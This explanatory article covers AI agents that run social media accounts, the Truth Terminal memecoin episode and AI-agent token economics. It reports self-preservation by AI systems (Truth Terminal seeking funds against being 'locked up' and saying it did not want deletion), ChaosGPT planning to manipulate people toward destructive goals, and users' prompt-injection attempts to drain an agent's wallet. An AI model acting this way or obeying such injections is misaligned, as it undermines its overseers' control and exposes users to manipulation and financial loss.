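# Autonomous AI agents gaining attention, money and influence on social media

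## What a social media agent is and how to judge its autonomy

A social media agent is a software system in which a language model runs an account on a social network. It reads other people's posts and writes and publishes its own, in some cases without anyone checking them first. Since 2024, such accounts have gathered followers, received cryptocurrency and moved token prices, though a person usually still made some of the decisions. The word "autonomous", which the press often uses for these accounts, is too broad because an account can write all its own posts and still stop posting when its owner stops paying for the server.

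### From language model to account holder

A language model takes in text and produces text that is likely to follow. On its own it has no account, no record of past conversations and no way to post. It becomes an *agent* when a program runs it in a loop and connects it to tools, which are functions that turn its output into actions such as posting, browsing or paying. The *operator* is the person or organisation that sets up an agent, pays for it and can stop it.

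Two open-source frameworks, Eliza and OpenClaw, show roughly what the operator has to put together. *Eliza* (Gao, Walters and colleagues, 2025) describes its framework as a system for agents that post on social media and trade cryptocurrency. OpenClaw is a general assistant that runs continuously on the user's own machine.

Both start from a persona. An Eliza operator writes a character file with the agent's background, traits and conversational style, plus a separate style for social media posts. OpenClaw keeps the persona in a plain text file called SOUL.md, which OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends filling with tone, opinions, humour and boundaries rather than a life story. The software puts this text into the model's prompt, so the account's voice usually begins as a human's instructions. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an introduction from Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern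 University, says that an OpenClaw agent can edit SOUL.md itself, so the voice can change later.

Agents also store their memory in files, because a language model retains nothing from one session to the next. The Bau Lab agents keep daily notes and periodically copy what matters into a long-term file, which they read in later sessions.

A posting tool holds the account's login credentials and passes finished text to the platform. An agent can handle money through a *wallet*, which consists of the cryptographic keys that control some cryptocurrency. Whoever holds the keys can spend it. Gao and colleagues list Eliza plugins for trading, bulk payments and managing token contracts, and they urge developers to build validation and error handling into any action with money at stake.

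Such an account appears to act on its own initiative because a timer, called the *heartbeat*, wakes the agent at set intervals, so a post at three in the morning is little evidence of autonomy. In OpenClaw, the default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour with certain Anthropic logins, according to its documentation. At each heartbeat, the software sends the model a fixed prompt telling it to read the checklist, follow it strictly, and return a stock acknowledgement if nothing needs attention. The operator can lengthen the interval, limit heartbeats to certain hours, or turn them off by setting the interval to zero.

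### One cycle, from feed to reply

Harbour Clerk, an account invented for this example, posts dry jokes about shipping news on X. Its operator, Dana, wrote the persona, gave the agent a wallet holding $200 in cryptocurrency, rents the server and pays the model company's bill.

At 9.30 the timer fires. The program collects the persona, the recent notes and the checklist, fetches new mentions of the account from X, and sends everything to the model as one long text. Three people have mentioned Harbour Clerk. Two posted insults, and one asked whether a blocked canal would make coffee more expensive. The model's output is also text, in a format the program can parse: the name of a tool (reply), the post to answer, and the wording of a two-line joke. The program calls the posting tool, X accepts or refuses the reply, and the program passes the outcome back to the model. The model may then request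 another action or write a note to memory, e.g. that this user likes coffee jokes. Then the run ends, and nothing happens until ten o'clock. *Form Without Function* (2026), by Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, describes much the same order in the instruction file of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents: check the feed, maybe comment, maybe post, move on.

An operator who wants control over what an agent posts can add a stop between the drafting and the posting tool. In the code that ElizaOS, the project behind Eliza, publishes for developers, a single "dry run" setting makes the posting function simulate a post instead of sending it. ElizaOS's *Basic Bot Setup*, by contrast, describes a sample account whose settings turn posting on and space posts at least 120 minutes apart. The same model with the same persona could run under either configuration, and its drafts would read the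 same.

Each cycle also costs money, because model companies bill by the token, a fragment of a word (unrelated to cryptocurrency tokens). OpenClaw estimates that a heartbeat uses about 100,000 tokens if it resends the full conversation history, and 2,000 to 5,000 if each run starts afresh. At 48 heartbeats a day, that is about 4.8 million tokens in the first case and at most 240,000 in the second.

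### Bots, ghostwriting and the precursors

The earliest relatives of these agents are scripted bots, which follow fixed rules, e.g. publishing an alert whenever instruments register an earthquake, and need no language model. When a person asks a chatbot for a draft and posts it by hand, the chatbot supplies only the wording. In a *semi-autonomous account*, an AI writes the posts while a human keeps at least one decision, such as approving posts or spending money. IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight* applies the term to Truth Terminal, an account on X whose creator, Andy Ayrey, approves its posts and decides whom it interacts with. Other agents publish their posts without human approval.

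Readers cannot easily tell these apart, because they see only text under a name. X requires automated accounts to carry a label, name their operator in the profile and link to a human-managed account. But X's *About automated account labels* defines an automated account as one that performs programmed actions through the platform's programming interface. That definition covers both a vaccine-appointment bot and a language model agent, so the label does not show whether a person approved a given post.

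Two experiments anticipated the current accounts. In 2022 the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher took an open language model, GPT-J, and trained it further on 134.5 million posts from 4chan's /pol/ board, a forum notorious for racism and conspiracy theories (Mellor 2022, *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*). He then had bots running the resulting model, GPT-4chan, post on the same board. They wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days, 15,000 of them within 24 hours, according to The Gradient, an online AI magazine. Users worked out from the frequency of the posts that a bot was writing them. GPT-4chan was arguably not yet an agent, because the model completed text and Kilcher's own code did the posting. Kilcher himself argued that his method would fail on most websites because they require logins, and even 4chan blocked him.

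In the spring of 2023, ChaosGPT came closer to autonomy. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* describes it as a modified version of Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model prompt itself, browse the web, save files and run code. A human supplied the name, a "destructive, power-hungry" character and goals that included wiping out humanity. The system then chose its own steps. It searched Google for the most powerful weapon ever built, produced a plan to gain power by manipulating people, and began to tweet. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) notes that it could not plan over the long term, hack computers, or survive and spread.

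### Five decisions

One way to judge an account's autonomy is to place it on a scale, as engineers have long done with automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment, and adopts for AI the five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang set out in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). At the lowest level, the human directs the work and the agent helps on request. At the next three, the human collaborates with the agent, then advises it, then only approves its actions. At the highest level, the human only observes and has no control except an emergency off switch.

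Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable model ask before every step or let a weak one run unattended. They also give reasons to think that approving an agent's actions differs less from observing them than it seems to. Approvers who lose interest may approve everything, and an agent that can earn revenue after one simple approval carries much the same risk as one that needs no approval.

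A single autonomy level still describes social media accounts poorly, because an operator can give up control of some decisions and keep control of others. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That is defensible if full autonomy means independence in every decision, but it would be misleading about publishing, which many agents already do without approval. Judging five decisions separately gives a clearer picture.

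Operators hand the model the decision of *what to write* more readily than any other, but they still influence it to varying degrees. The persona they give the model can be one line or several pages with sample posts to imitate. An operator who generates twenty drafts and keeps one is also, in effect, writing the post by choosing it.

Human approval, if there is any, is part of deciding *whether to publish*. Outsiders cannot tell from the posts whether a person approved them. The best evidence would be logs that include rejected drafts. Without those logs, outsiders have to rely on what the operator says.

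*Whom to answer* is partly up to the platform. X allows automated replies only to users who engaged first, limits them to one per interaction, and requires prior approval for AI-generated ones. Since 23 February 2026, it has also blocked replies sent through its API unless the original poster has mentioned or quoted the replying account (Cubbins, 2026). Enterprise customers and public utility apps are exempt, and automated posts that are not replies are unaffected. An agent on a standard plan can therefore no longer use the API to seek attention by replying uninvited to famous people's posts, however much freedom its operator gives it.

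An agent's control over *how to spend* depends on who holds the keys to the wallet. If only the operator holds them, the agent can request a purchase but cannot make one, even if it claims in its posts that the money is its own. If the software can sign transactions, the agent's control also depends on any limits, such as a cap on each payment or a list of permitted recipients. An operator who keeps a copy of the keys can empty the wallet at any time.

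*Whether the system keeps running* depends on the server, the model company's bill, the heartbeat setting and the account's standing with the platform. Carrigan's *The coming deluge of desperate messages from trapped LLMs* discusses an incident in a multi-agent exercise called AI Village. Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck on technical faults and could not use Gmail to report them to the organisers. It published a plea for human help on the website Telegraph, apparently without direct instruction. Carrigan cautions against reading the message as an accurate account of the failure or as a sign of inner desperation. The incident still shows that an agent can be free to publish while being unable to get itself working again.

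Dana's arrangement for Harbour Clerk gives a different answer on almost every line.

| Decision | Who makes it for Harbour Clerk |
|---|---|
| What to write | The model, within Dana's persona |
| Whether to publish | The model; Dana reads the posts afterwards, if at all |
| Whom to answer | The model, among the users whom X lets it answer |
| How to spend | The model up to $10 a day, Dana above that |
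| Whether it keeps running | Dana, who pays both bills and can switch it off |

Harbour Clerk is about as autonomous as an account can be in writing its posts, but it depends entirely on Dana to stay online. If Dana's bank card expires, it will stop posting jokes. The $200 in its wallet can keep it running only if the server company and the model company accept cryptocurrency and the agent is able to pay them. The term "semi-autonomous" covers both Harbour Clerk and an account whose owner vets every word.

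### Attention, money and influence

Attention, money and influence are separate, but reports on AI-run accounts often treat a follower count as a measure of wealth, and wealth as a measure of power. Attention means views, followers, likes and replies. Posting a lot does not guarantee it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3% of comments on Moltbook received no upvotes.

Figures about money need more care, because much of the money in this field is in *memecoins*, cryptocurrency tokens with no product behind them, whose price depends on attention. Headlines usually give a memecoin's *market capitalisation*, which is the latest price times the number of tokens in existence. Suppose a stranger issues a billion Harbour Clerk tokens and sends 50 million of them to the account's wallet. Neither Dana nor the agent has to agree, since anyone can send tokens to an address they know. If the last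 trade was at 2 cents, the market capitalisation is $20 million and the wallet's share is $1 million. That $1 million is *paper wealth*, which means holdings valued at the latest price.

Selling a large holding of tokens can bring in far less than its paper value. Many memecoins trade through a pool that holds reserves of the token and a more established currency, and a program buys and sells from the pool by formula. A common formula keeps the product of the two reserves constant. Suppose the pool holds 10 million tokens and $200,000, which matches the price of 2 cents. If the agent sells all its 50 million tokens into the pool, the pool then holds 60 million tokens, and its dollar reserve must fall to (10 million × $200,000) ÷ 60 million, or about $33,300. The agent receives the difference, roughly $166,700 before fees, which is a sixth of the $1 million paper value. The sale also lowers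 the price by 97%, so everyone else's tokens lose nearly all their value.

The agent may not be able to spend the $166,700 in cash it received, because Dana may hold the only keys to the wallet or keep the money as her own income. The stranger who issued the token, and any early buyers who sold before the agent did, may have made more than either Dana or the agent.

Influence means causing people to believe or do something they otherwise would not. It is the hardest of these quantities to establish because it requires a comparison, either with people who did not see the posts or with the same people beforehand. A joke about canal tolls can get a million views without changing anybody's mind about the tolls. If a post causes a rush to buy a token, the account has influence in the narrow sense that it changed what people did. But a trader may buy without believing the post, only because other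 traders are likely to react to it.

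## How Truth Terminal turned posts into a crypto fortune

In October 2024, a real account, Truth Terminal, went through something close to the Harbour Clerk example. A stranger created a cryptocurrency token based on one of the account's running jokes, and other people sent the account about 1.93 million of the tokens. Ten days later, commentators were calling it the first AI millionaire. The model supplied the joke, its creator, Andy Ayrey, looked after the money, and strangers did most of the rest.

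### A religion from two chatbots

In early 2024 Ayrey, an independent AI researcher, was having long conversations with Claude Opus, a model made by Anthropic. He then set two copies of the model to talk to each other endlessly, according to a 2025 profile by Blake Dodge in the online publication Pirate Wires, which draws on an interview with Ayrey. He published the transcripts on a website called Infinite Backrooms.

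His prompts did much to shape the output. He prompted one copy with talk of self-awareness and consciousness, and had the other pretend to be a computer. Shanahan and Singler (2024) describe the computer technique in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, using a similar conversation Shanahan had with Claude in March 2024. The opening prompt tells the model to act as the command line of a godlike machine, the user types made-up commands, and the model invents the machine's responses. After a few rounds, the model readily produces myths, deities and prophecies. Shanahan and Singler caution that they improvised their prompts and cannot say exactly how each one shaped the conversation.

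Ayrey's two copies produced some 9,000 conversations. He says about a third converged on ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. In one conversation, the copies invented a religion around "goatse", an obscene photograph that people on the early web tricked each other into opening. Ayrey thought it "quite a sticky meme" and wrote a paper about it, with Claude Opus as co-author. So Ayrey himself had picked this theme out of thousands of transcripts before Truth Terminal existed.

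Truth Terminal is a version of Llama 70B, a model whose files anyone can download and train further. Ayrey wanted a stand-in for himself that could keep talking to Claude, so he trained the model on his side of their conversations. He told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that this took perhaps 500 megabytes of text. Because he made a coding error, the training data over-represented the moments when he had said something that made Claude refuse, and the model became a crude, attention-seeking version of him with a fixation on the goatse religion. That theme, which later made money, came partly from two chatbots, partly from Ayrey's taste and partly from the coding error.

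### Followers and a $50,000 grant

Ayrey gave the model an account on X in June 2024, according to *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*, Squiffs's report for the crypto news site The Defiant. Dodge puts the start in July. The account gained 8,000 followers in its first week. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was among the first few dozen followers and began negotiating with it in public.

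The model wrote Andreessen a request for $10,000 to $15,000 for "ai tunings" and another $20,000 to $30,000 as financial security in case it got "locked up". International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reported that Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin as a one-time grant and that Ayrey confirmed it had arrived. This was the most direct case in the story of the model's own words bringing in money. Still, Andreessen knew he was talking to a bot and found the exchange entertaining, so the grant is weak evidence that an AI account could raise money from people without his wealth or sense of humour.

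The grant's role in what followed is less clear. A summary of the podcast episode by Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), *Truth Terminal*, credits the money with sparking the model's ambition to launch a token. But Squiffs quotes the model pitching Andreessen a token during the grant negotiation, one that only people who had engaged enough with the model could buy. The pitch and the publicity probably mattered more than the bitcoin. After the account mentioned a token, users began "farming" interactions with it, presumably hoping to qualify to buy, and this activity gradually declined until October. So some of the attention Truth Terminal received in the summer of 2024 already came from people hoping to make money from it.

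### How strangers made GOAT and got it promoted

In October the model posted an idea for "a new species of goatse" called Goatseus Maximus. It added, "I'm going to keep writing about it until I manifest it into existence." An anonymous user of pump.fun, a website for creating memecoins, then created a token with that name and the ticker GOAT. CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* page identifies this person only as @EZX7c1. The philosopher Seth Lazar notes in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (2024) that Ayrey had signalled in August that he meant to do something similar. Ayrey denied at the time that he or the model had made GOAT.

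Lazar credits other automated accounts with part of the rise. One was Fi, an AI account on X that had already inspired its own coin, which did not take off. After Fi had an exchange with Truth Terminal, an X user invited Truth Terminal to post a wallet address to receive some GOAT, and it did. Lazar also describes swarms of bots on X that look for prominent memes, draw attention to them and advertise new tokens named after them. The sequence of events he describes is plausible, but he does not count the bots' posts or trades, so the size of their contribution is unknown.

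Squiffs gives the leading part to human traders, who bought GOAT and then coaxed the model into talking about it. This probably did not take much persuasion, since a model whose prompt is full of messages about a token is likely to write about the token. Ayrey saw this happening. "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling," he wrote, meaning that every continuation the model was producing promoted some coin, and he said he would have to rethink how it handled mentions. The account went on to declare, "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana". (Solana is the blockchain on which GOAT trades.)

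Promoters also sought publicity by sending tokens to Truth Terminal's wallet. Anyone can look up what a wallet on a public blockchain contains, and traders were watching this one. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* compares the wallet to a billboard, because sending tokens there puts their ticker in front of everyone who checks. Less than two weeks after GOAT's launch, the wallet contained over 300 different tokens, most of them without real value. Someone who has just created a billion tokens can give away a few million at almost no cost, and one friendly post could multiply the value of the rest. Much of what the press described as the AI's earnings resembled free samples sent to reviewers.

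Speculators drove GOAT's market capitalisation from $4,000 at launch to $19 million by the time Squiffs wrote. It was just under $300 million the following week, when Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* valued the bot's wallet at more than $500,000. By 24 October the exchange Binance was offering a futures contract on GOAT with up to 75 times leverage, which lets a trader with $100 bet on the price as if holding $7,500 of the token.

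Somebody noticed a spelling mistake in one of the posts and concluded that a human was writing them. According to Lazar, GOAT's price then plummeted. The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* (2024) reports Ayrey's reply that language models make typos because they predict what comes next in a text. The price recovered and went higher. If Lazar has the cause right, traders were paying partly for the belief that an AI had written the posts, since the posts had not changed. But GOAT also fell sharply without any such scare. The Block recorded a one-day drop of nearly 17% on 25 October and attributed it to cooling interest.

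Shanahan and Singler call the episode a vivid illustration of "hyperstition", a term for fictions that help to make themselves real. The label fits in that the model wrote that it would bring Goatseus Maximus into existence, and within days people were trading it. But the people who made it real stood to profit from doing so. A similar post that offered no prospect of profit, from an account no trader was watching, would probably not have come true.

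### What the model decided and what Ayrey decided

Ayrey said in October 2024 that the model "wrote all the tweets itself", according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. But he told Agnew in an interview that he selects "branches" of the bot's output, which are different possible continuations of the same text, and generates more text from them, working towards something novel. He therefore steered the output by choosing among branches, even if he typed none of it.

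Accounts conflict on whether a human approved Truth Terminal's posts. The Block describes an AI that posts without human intervention, while IBM says Ayrey approves what it posts. According to Lazar, the model could post anything, including sexual material, except racism, which Ayrey filtered out. Ayrey mentioned to Dodge "some of the stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet", so he evidently blocked some posts, whether or not he read every one beforehand.

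He also chose which posts the model replied to, and it received only a limited stream of other people's messages. GOAT reached the wallet because Truth Terminal answered a request for its address. If Ayrey was selecting replies that day in the way Lazar describes, he let the model answer the message that led to its fortune.

The model had no control over spending. Blockworks noted in October 2024 that it could not sign transactions, and Ayrey said that he managed the wallet. The arrangement had an advantage. Many users tried prompt injection, i.e. they wrote messages to the bot that were meant to work as instructions, in this case to send them its funds. Lazar points out that this was futile, because the model could act only through Ayrey, who would presumably not fall for it. (Later agents that hold their own keys lack this protection.)

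Ayrey also controlled whether the system kept running. According to Ayrey, the model told him that it did not want to be deleted and that it felt sad when he turned it off after playing with it.

Ayrey nevertheless gives the model a good deal of credit. IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey* page quotes his 21 October 2024 summary of the affair, which includes the line "misaligned language model persuades human". He told Agnew that the model, through its humour and stickiness, had "persuaded me" to act on its behalf. In the same answer he wondered whether the agent was the model, the bot, or the ideas, which were compelling enough that people made coins out of them.

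Lazar argues that the rise of Truth Terminal was "definitely not about AIs acting wholly autonomously, without human involvement". He calls Ayrey the agent's agent, somebody who acts for the model after consulting it. Lazar and Ayrey agree that Ayrey handled the money, but they differ over how much credit the model deserves for what he did with it. Ayrey's claim is difficult to test because he trained the model on his own words, enjoyed its company and could have refused it at any time. The way decisions were divided between Ayrey and the model supports Lazar's view. Even so, neither the model nor Ayrey had to make a trade for the wallet's value to pass a million dollars, because other people's gifts and bids were enough once its address was public.

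Lazar still takes the case as a warning. He argues that markets and laws suit people's strengths and weaknesses, and that agents will have different ones. He worries most about how agents will affect each other, and expects repeats of the "flash crashes" that followed the introduction of high-frequency trading. He would not ban agents from markets, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce. Regulators could limit how fast or at what hours agents may trade, but an agent with a shrewd human proxy could work within such limits. He prefers open research, and would let small upheavals like this one expose weaknesses while the damage is slight. The GOAT case supports his point about human proxies well, but it is weaker evidence for his point about interacting agents, because nobody has shown how much Fi or the bots contributed to the price.

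### What the tokens would have fetched

Lazar dates the first million to 20 October 2024, when GOAT peaked for the first time at $0.52. The sum is simple:

1.93 million × $0.52 = $1,003,600

The Block puts the milestone two days earlier and attributes it to another gift, a token called Fartcoin. Both versions describe paper wealth.

To see what a sale might have brought, suppose that the only place to sell GOAT was a single pool holding 5 million tokens and $2.6 million, which matches a price of $0.52. This pool is invented. It works by the constant-product rule from the Harbour Clerk example, under which a pool with x tokens and y dollars pays a seller of d tokens, before fees:

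proceeds = y × d ÷ (x + d)

With Truth Terminal's figures, the sale would bring in $2.6 million × 1.93 ÷ 6.93, or about $724,000. That is 28% less than the tokens' paper value, and the sale would lower the price by 48%, to about $0.27.

Dividing the proceeds by the paper value, which is d × y ÷ x, gives x ÷ (x + d). The fraction of the paper value that the seller receives therefore depends only on the size of the holding relative to the pool's stock of tokens. GOAT was a fairly favourable case, because the wallet held about 0.2% of the billion tokens, and by 25 October Lazar thought the market had enough people for the wallet to realise a good part of the value without moving the price.

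SCOOP was much less favourable for a seller. Fans searching the transcripts of the two Claudes had found a sketch of a token by that name, with half the supply reserved for its inventor. Somebody promptly created it and sent the reserved share to Truth Terminal. Blockworks reports that these tokens were worth over $7 million one morning and $4.4 million later the same day. Since the wallet held half of all SCOOP, a pool could hold at most the other half, and selling into it at the later price would have raised at most half the paper value, or $2.2 million. If the pool had held 5% of the supply, the sale would have raised 5 ÷ 55 of the paper value, or $400,000.

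In January 2025 Ayrey and a finance committee discussed how to manage the wallet's holdings without disturbing the market, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*. They accepted an anonymous offer for part of the Fartcoin and completed the sale privately on 21 January. The buyer had to agree not to resell in a way that would affect the price. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* quotes Ayrey as saying the tokens had to be "held responsibly". The sale was well timed, since Fartcoin's market capitalisation had reached $2.4 billion that month. It turned some of the paper wealth into spendable money, although the sellers used part of the proceeds to buy more GOAT.

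### The foundation and the fall in price

In October 2024, Ayrey promised to transfer the wallet to a trust or similar legal entity. In January 2025 he set up a foundation, which Dodge says allows the AI to enter into contracts with the help of human custodians. Decisions about the money thus moved from one human to several. According to ChainCatcher, the foundation is meant to protect Truth Terminal from outside interference and provide it with legal and development support. The founders see it as a temporary step toward making Truth Terminal an autonomous entity.

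The account had about a quarter of a million followers when Dodge's profile appeared. Its popularity had made it a target, and one user got it to post about a token by threatening to throw the AI into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually built a filter that reduced its exchanges about cryptocurrency. He also began using conversations at his research lab, Upward Spiral, to try to teach the model kinder values. He said it had become sweeter and had repeatedly offered to give him all its memecoin money.

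That money would now be worth far less if it had stayed in GOAT. The token peaked at $1.36 on 17 November 2024, according to CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price* page. In April 2026 it was worth less than two cents, and on 24 November 2026 Solana Compass' *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) Coin Price* page listed it at about one cent, with a market capitalisation of $10.15 million. The table applies these prices to the original gift of 1.93 million tokens and excludes any the foundation bought later.

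| Date | Price of GOAT | Paper value of 1.93 million GOAT | Source of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2024 | $0.52 | $1,003,600 | Lazar |
| 17 November 2024 | $1.36 | $2,624,800 | CoinMarketCap |
| April 2026 | $0.01885 | $36,400 | CoinMarketCap |
| 24 November 2026 | $0.0102 | $19,700 | Solana Compass |

In April 2026, CoinMarketCap put GOAT's liquidity, meaning the value of the reserves in its trading pools, at 7.64% of its market capitalisation, or about $1.4 million. Solana Compass reported $522,966 in November, although its own list of pools includes one with $1.02 million. If either November figure is treated as a single pool, half GOAT and half dollars, the formula gives between $18,300 and $19,000 for selling the 1.93 million tokens. That is close to their paper value, because the gift is now small relative to the pool. But if all GOAT holders tried to sell, most of the token's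 $10.15 million market capitalisation could not be turned into cash. Under the same single-pool assumption, the dollar side is worth only $260,000 to $510,000, though centralised exchanges provide some further buyers.

Ayrey said in October 2024 that other people had given him 1.25 million GOAT tokens, then worth over $800,000. He had passed some GOAT on to friends and AI researchers, and said he had made no trades since the hype began because he knew too much about how the system worked. If he still had all 1.25 million tokens in November 2026, they were worth about $12,750. A hacker who took over Ayrey's account made money by promoting tokens and then dumping them on the buyers. Ayrey said the hacker gambled the money away in online casinos.

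The earliest buyers had the best opportunities. CoinMarketCap's lowest recorded price for GOAT is $0.0000195, on 10 October 2024. At that price, $100 would have bought about 5.1 million GOAT, ignoring the purchase's effect on the price. Ten days later, those tokens would have had a paper value of $2.7 million, well over twice that of the GOAT in the AI's wallet. Anyone who bought at the November peak and held for two years lost more than 99%.

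## What AI agent tokens earned, and for whom

Truth Terminal got its token from a stranger. From October 2024, a platform called Virtuals Protocol let anyone set up an AI agent and issue a token for it. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, count more than 17,000 agents launched there by September 2025. Platforms earned fees from trading in such tokens whether prices rose or fell. Most buyers lost money, although the median loss was under $30 for each token whose holders Yu and colleagues could track.

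### A token for every agent

Virtuals gives each agent a wallet, a token and software that plans its actions. Creating an agent costs 100 VIRTUAL, the platform's currency, according to the crypto news site Forkast. Buyers of an agent's token must first acquire VIRTUAL, so demand for the token adds to demand for VIRTUAL. Once buyers have put in about 42,000 VIRTUAL, the token "graduates" to an ordinary trading pool.

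The main alternative was the Eliza framework, which became popular through ai16z, an investment fund with an AI trading agent. The fund's name played on a16z, the usual abbreviation of Andreessen Horowitz, and the project renamed itself ElizaOS in January 2025 to avoid confusion with the firm. Its token reached a market capitalisation of $2.7 billion that month.

Before a token graduates, buyers trade with a program that raises the price after every purchase, following a formula known as a bonding curve. Ding, Luo and Xu, in *Decompose Market Manipulation Strategies*, give the exact formula for pump.fun, the site where GOAT started. When buyers have paid in x SOL (Solana's currency), the price of one token in SOL is:

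P = (30 + x)² ÷ (30 × 1,073,000,191)

On pump.fun, the first SOL buys about 34.6 million tokens. After buyers have paid in 84 SOL, the next SOL buys about 2.5 million. Virtuals uses different numbers but gives early buyers the same kind of advantage, regardless of what the agent posts. Automated traders called snipers compete to buy early. From a sample of 6,000 pump.fun tokens, Ding and colleagues estimate that somebody bought within about two seconds of launch in 84% of cases.

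### Who collected the fees

Virtuals charges a 1% fee on each trade in an agent's token. Blockworks' *Virtuals* describes rules under which the platform kept this fee until the token graduated, after which it went to the agent's owner to cover running costs. According to a more recent Blockworks page, the creator receives 70% of the fee on graduated tokens and Virtuals' treasury receives 30%. At that rate, $10 million of trading in a graduated token earns its creator $70,000, even if the token's price falls to near zero.

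DefiLlama's *Virtuals Protocol (VIRTUAL)* page records $57.9 million in fees between October 2024 and September 2025. Quarterly fees fell from $20.63 million to $7.01 million over that year. DefiLlama counts all the fees as the platform's revenue, but Blockworks subtracts the creators' share, so Virtuals may have kept much less. Holders of VIRTUAL received no income in any quarter.

Operators can also receive tokens. According to Datawallet's *What is Virtuals Protocol?*, Unicorn, a launch system that Virtuals introduced in late 2025, allocates half of a token's supply to the team. Unicorn discourages snipers with a tax that starts at 99% and falls by one percentage point a minute until it reaches 1%. Virtuals uses the proceeds to buy and destroy the agent's token, which supports the price for the remaining holders, including the team.

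Agents earn far less from selling services. Coin Bureau, a crypto education site, cites the platform's own figure of $4.08 million in total agent revenue by 7 October 2026, about a fourteenth of the fees from that first year. Blockworks reports that when a service is sold through Virtuals' marketplace for agents, 60% of the charge goes to the agent's human team and 30% to token buybacks. Forkast describes another usage fee that goes directly into the agent's wallet, though this does not establish who holds the wallet's keys. Coin Bureau points out that buying the token does not automatically give anyone a share in the business.

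Ding and colleagues measured what creators made from trading their own tokens, though for pump.fun memecoins in general, not AI agent tokens specifically. Creators earned $104 per token on average, and $161 more if they used hidden wallets to buy at the start. In roughly half of price collapses, the creator started the selling. Other traders lost about $6 each on average, so a creator needed many traders or many launches to make a living.

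By early 2026, much of the remaining value was in VIRTUAL, the platform's own token. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 projects that combine AI agents with blockchains, 13 of which had listed tokens. In February 2026, Virtuals had a market capitalisation of $409 million, about 90% of the total for the 13 projects. Most tokens of end-user applications were worth less than $1 million. Xia and colleagues attribute this partly to the rule that routes all agent token trading through VIRTUAL. Their sample leaves out ElizaOS, so the 90% is not a share of the whole market.

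### What token holders got

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* is the fullest account of the losses. Some of its authors work in the industry, Yu and Sui at the investment firm Pantera Capital and Zhao at the blockchain company Ava Labs. The team started with 1,900 AI-tagged crypto projects that had traded between October 2024 and November 2025, and 182 venture-funded ones, with some overlap. Of these, 1,035 were investment agents, which the team defined as systems that operate on public blockchains, exist mainly for investing and present themselves as AI. The team then picked ten for close study, favouring large projects of different types, so the ten are not a random sample.

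Only three of the ten actively traded with pooled money. Two placed funds in passive strategies, and five, including Truth Terminal and an account called aixbt, gave advice or simulated trades. Even when a project published its wallet address, Yu and colleagues could not tell whether software had started a transaction or a person had signed it by hand. Among framework developers, the ElizaOS team said that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight, and the Virtuals team said that most agents were basic connections to other services. In ElizaOS, trading is an optional plugin, and outsiders cannot see which plugins an operator has installed. Buyers of a token advertised as an AI investor therefore had little way to check whether the AI made any investments.

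The study measured returns for the 925,323 wallets that held tokens from 11 projects on Solana. It left out agents on Virtuals because people buy VIRTUAL for many reasons, and the authors could not assign those purchases to particular agents. The study calculated gains and losses from daily balances and prices. For example, if a wallet gains 1,000 tokens on a day when the median price is $1, that counts as a $1,000 purchase. If the wallet later loses 400 tokens on a day when the price is $1.50, that counts as a sale with a $200 profit. At a latest price of 10 cents, the remaining 600 tokens show a paper loss of $540, so the wallet's total loss is $340.

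The table gives the results at the end of February 2026. The combined results for ai16z and Aiccelerate DAO are the study's mean result multiplied by the number of wallets.

| Project | Wallets | Median result | Share in profit | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | 323,320 | −$3.93 | 26.1% | −$4.5 million |
| Truth Terminal (GOAT) | 287,946 | −$0.01 | 35.8% | +$24.1 million |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | −$0.19 | 23.7% | +$8.4 million |
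| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | −$29.69 | 6.2% | −$165.8 million |
| Seven others | 81,642 | −$21.05 to $0 | 4.3% to 27.5% | −$53.9 million |

Together the holders were down $191.7 million, the figure given in the study's abstract, but that total is less reliable than it looks. Aiccelerate DAO, with about 1% of the wallets, accounts for 86% of it, and a single wallet there shows a loss of $56.7 million. The method treats any arrival of tokens as a purchase at that day's price, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish transfers from trades. If a team received free tokens at the top of the market and kept them, the method would count the fall in price as an enormous loss. The medians and the shares of holders in profit are more reliable, since one unusual wallet barely affects them.

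The most successful 1% of profitable wallets, 2,590 in all, took 81.4% of the gains, or $1.81 billion, an average of roughly $700,000 each. (The abstract calls them the top 1% of wallets, but they are under 0.3% of all wallets.) This implies total gains of about $2.2 billion and total losses of about $2.4 billion, both far larger than the net figure. Insiders probably made more than the estimates show, because the calculation assigns a purchase price to tokens they received for free.

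How much people made or lost depended mostly on when they bought and sold. The tokens peaked within a few weeks of each other around the start of 2025 and then fell by 93% on average, while SOL fell 54% from its own peak to its low. At the height of the boom, holders had paper gains of $2.4 billion by one of the study's figures and $3.85 billion by another.

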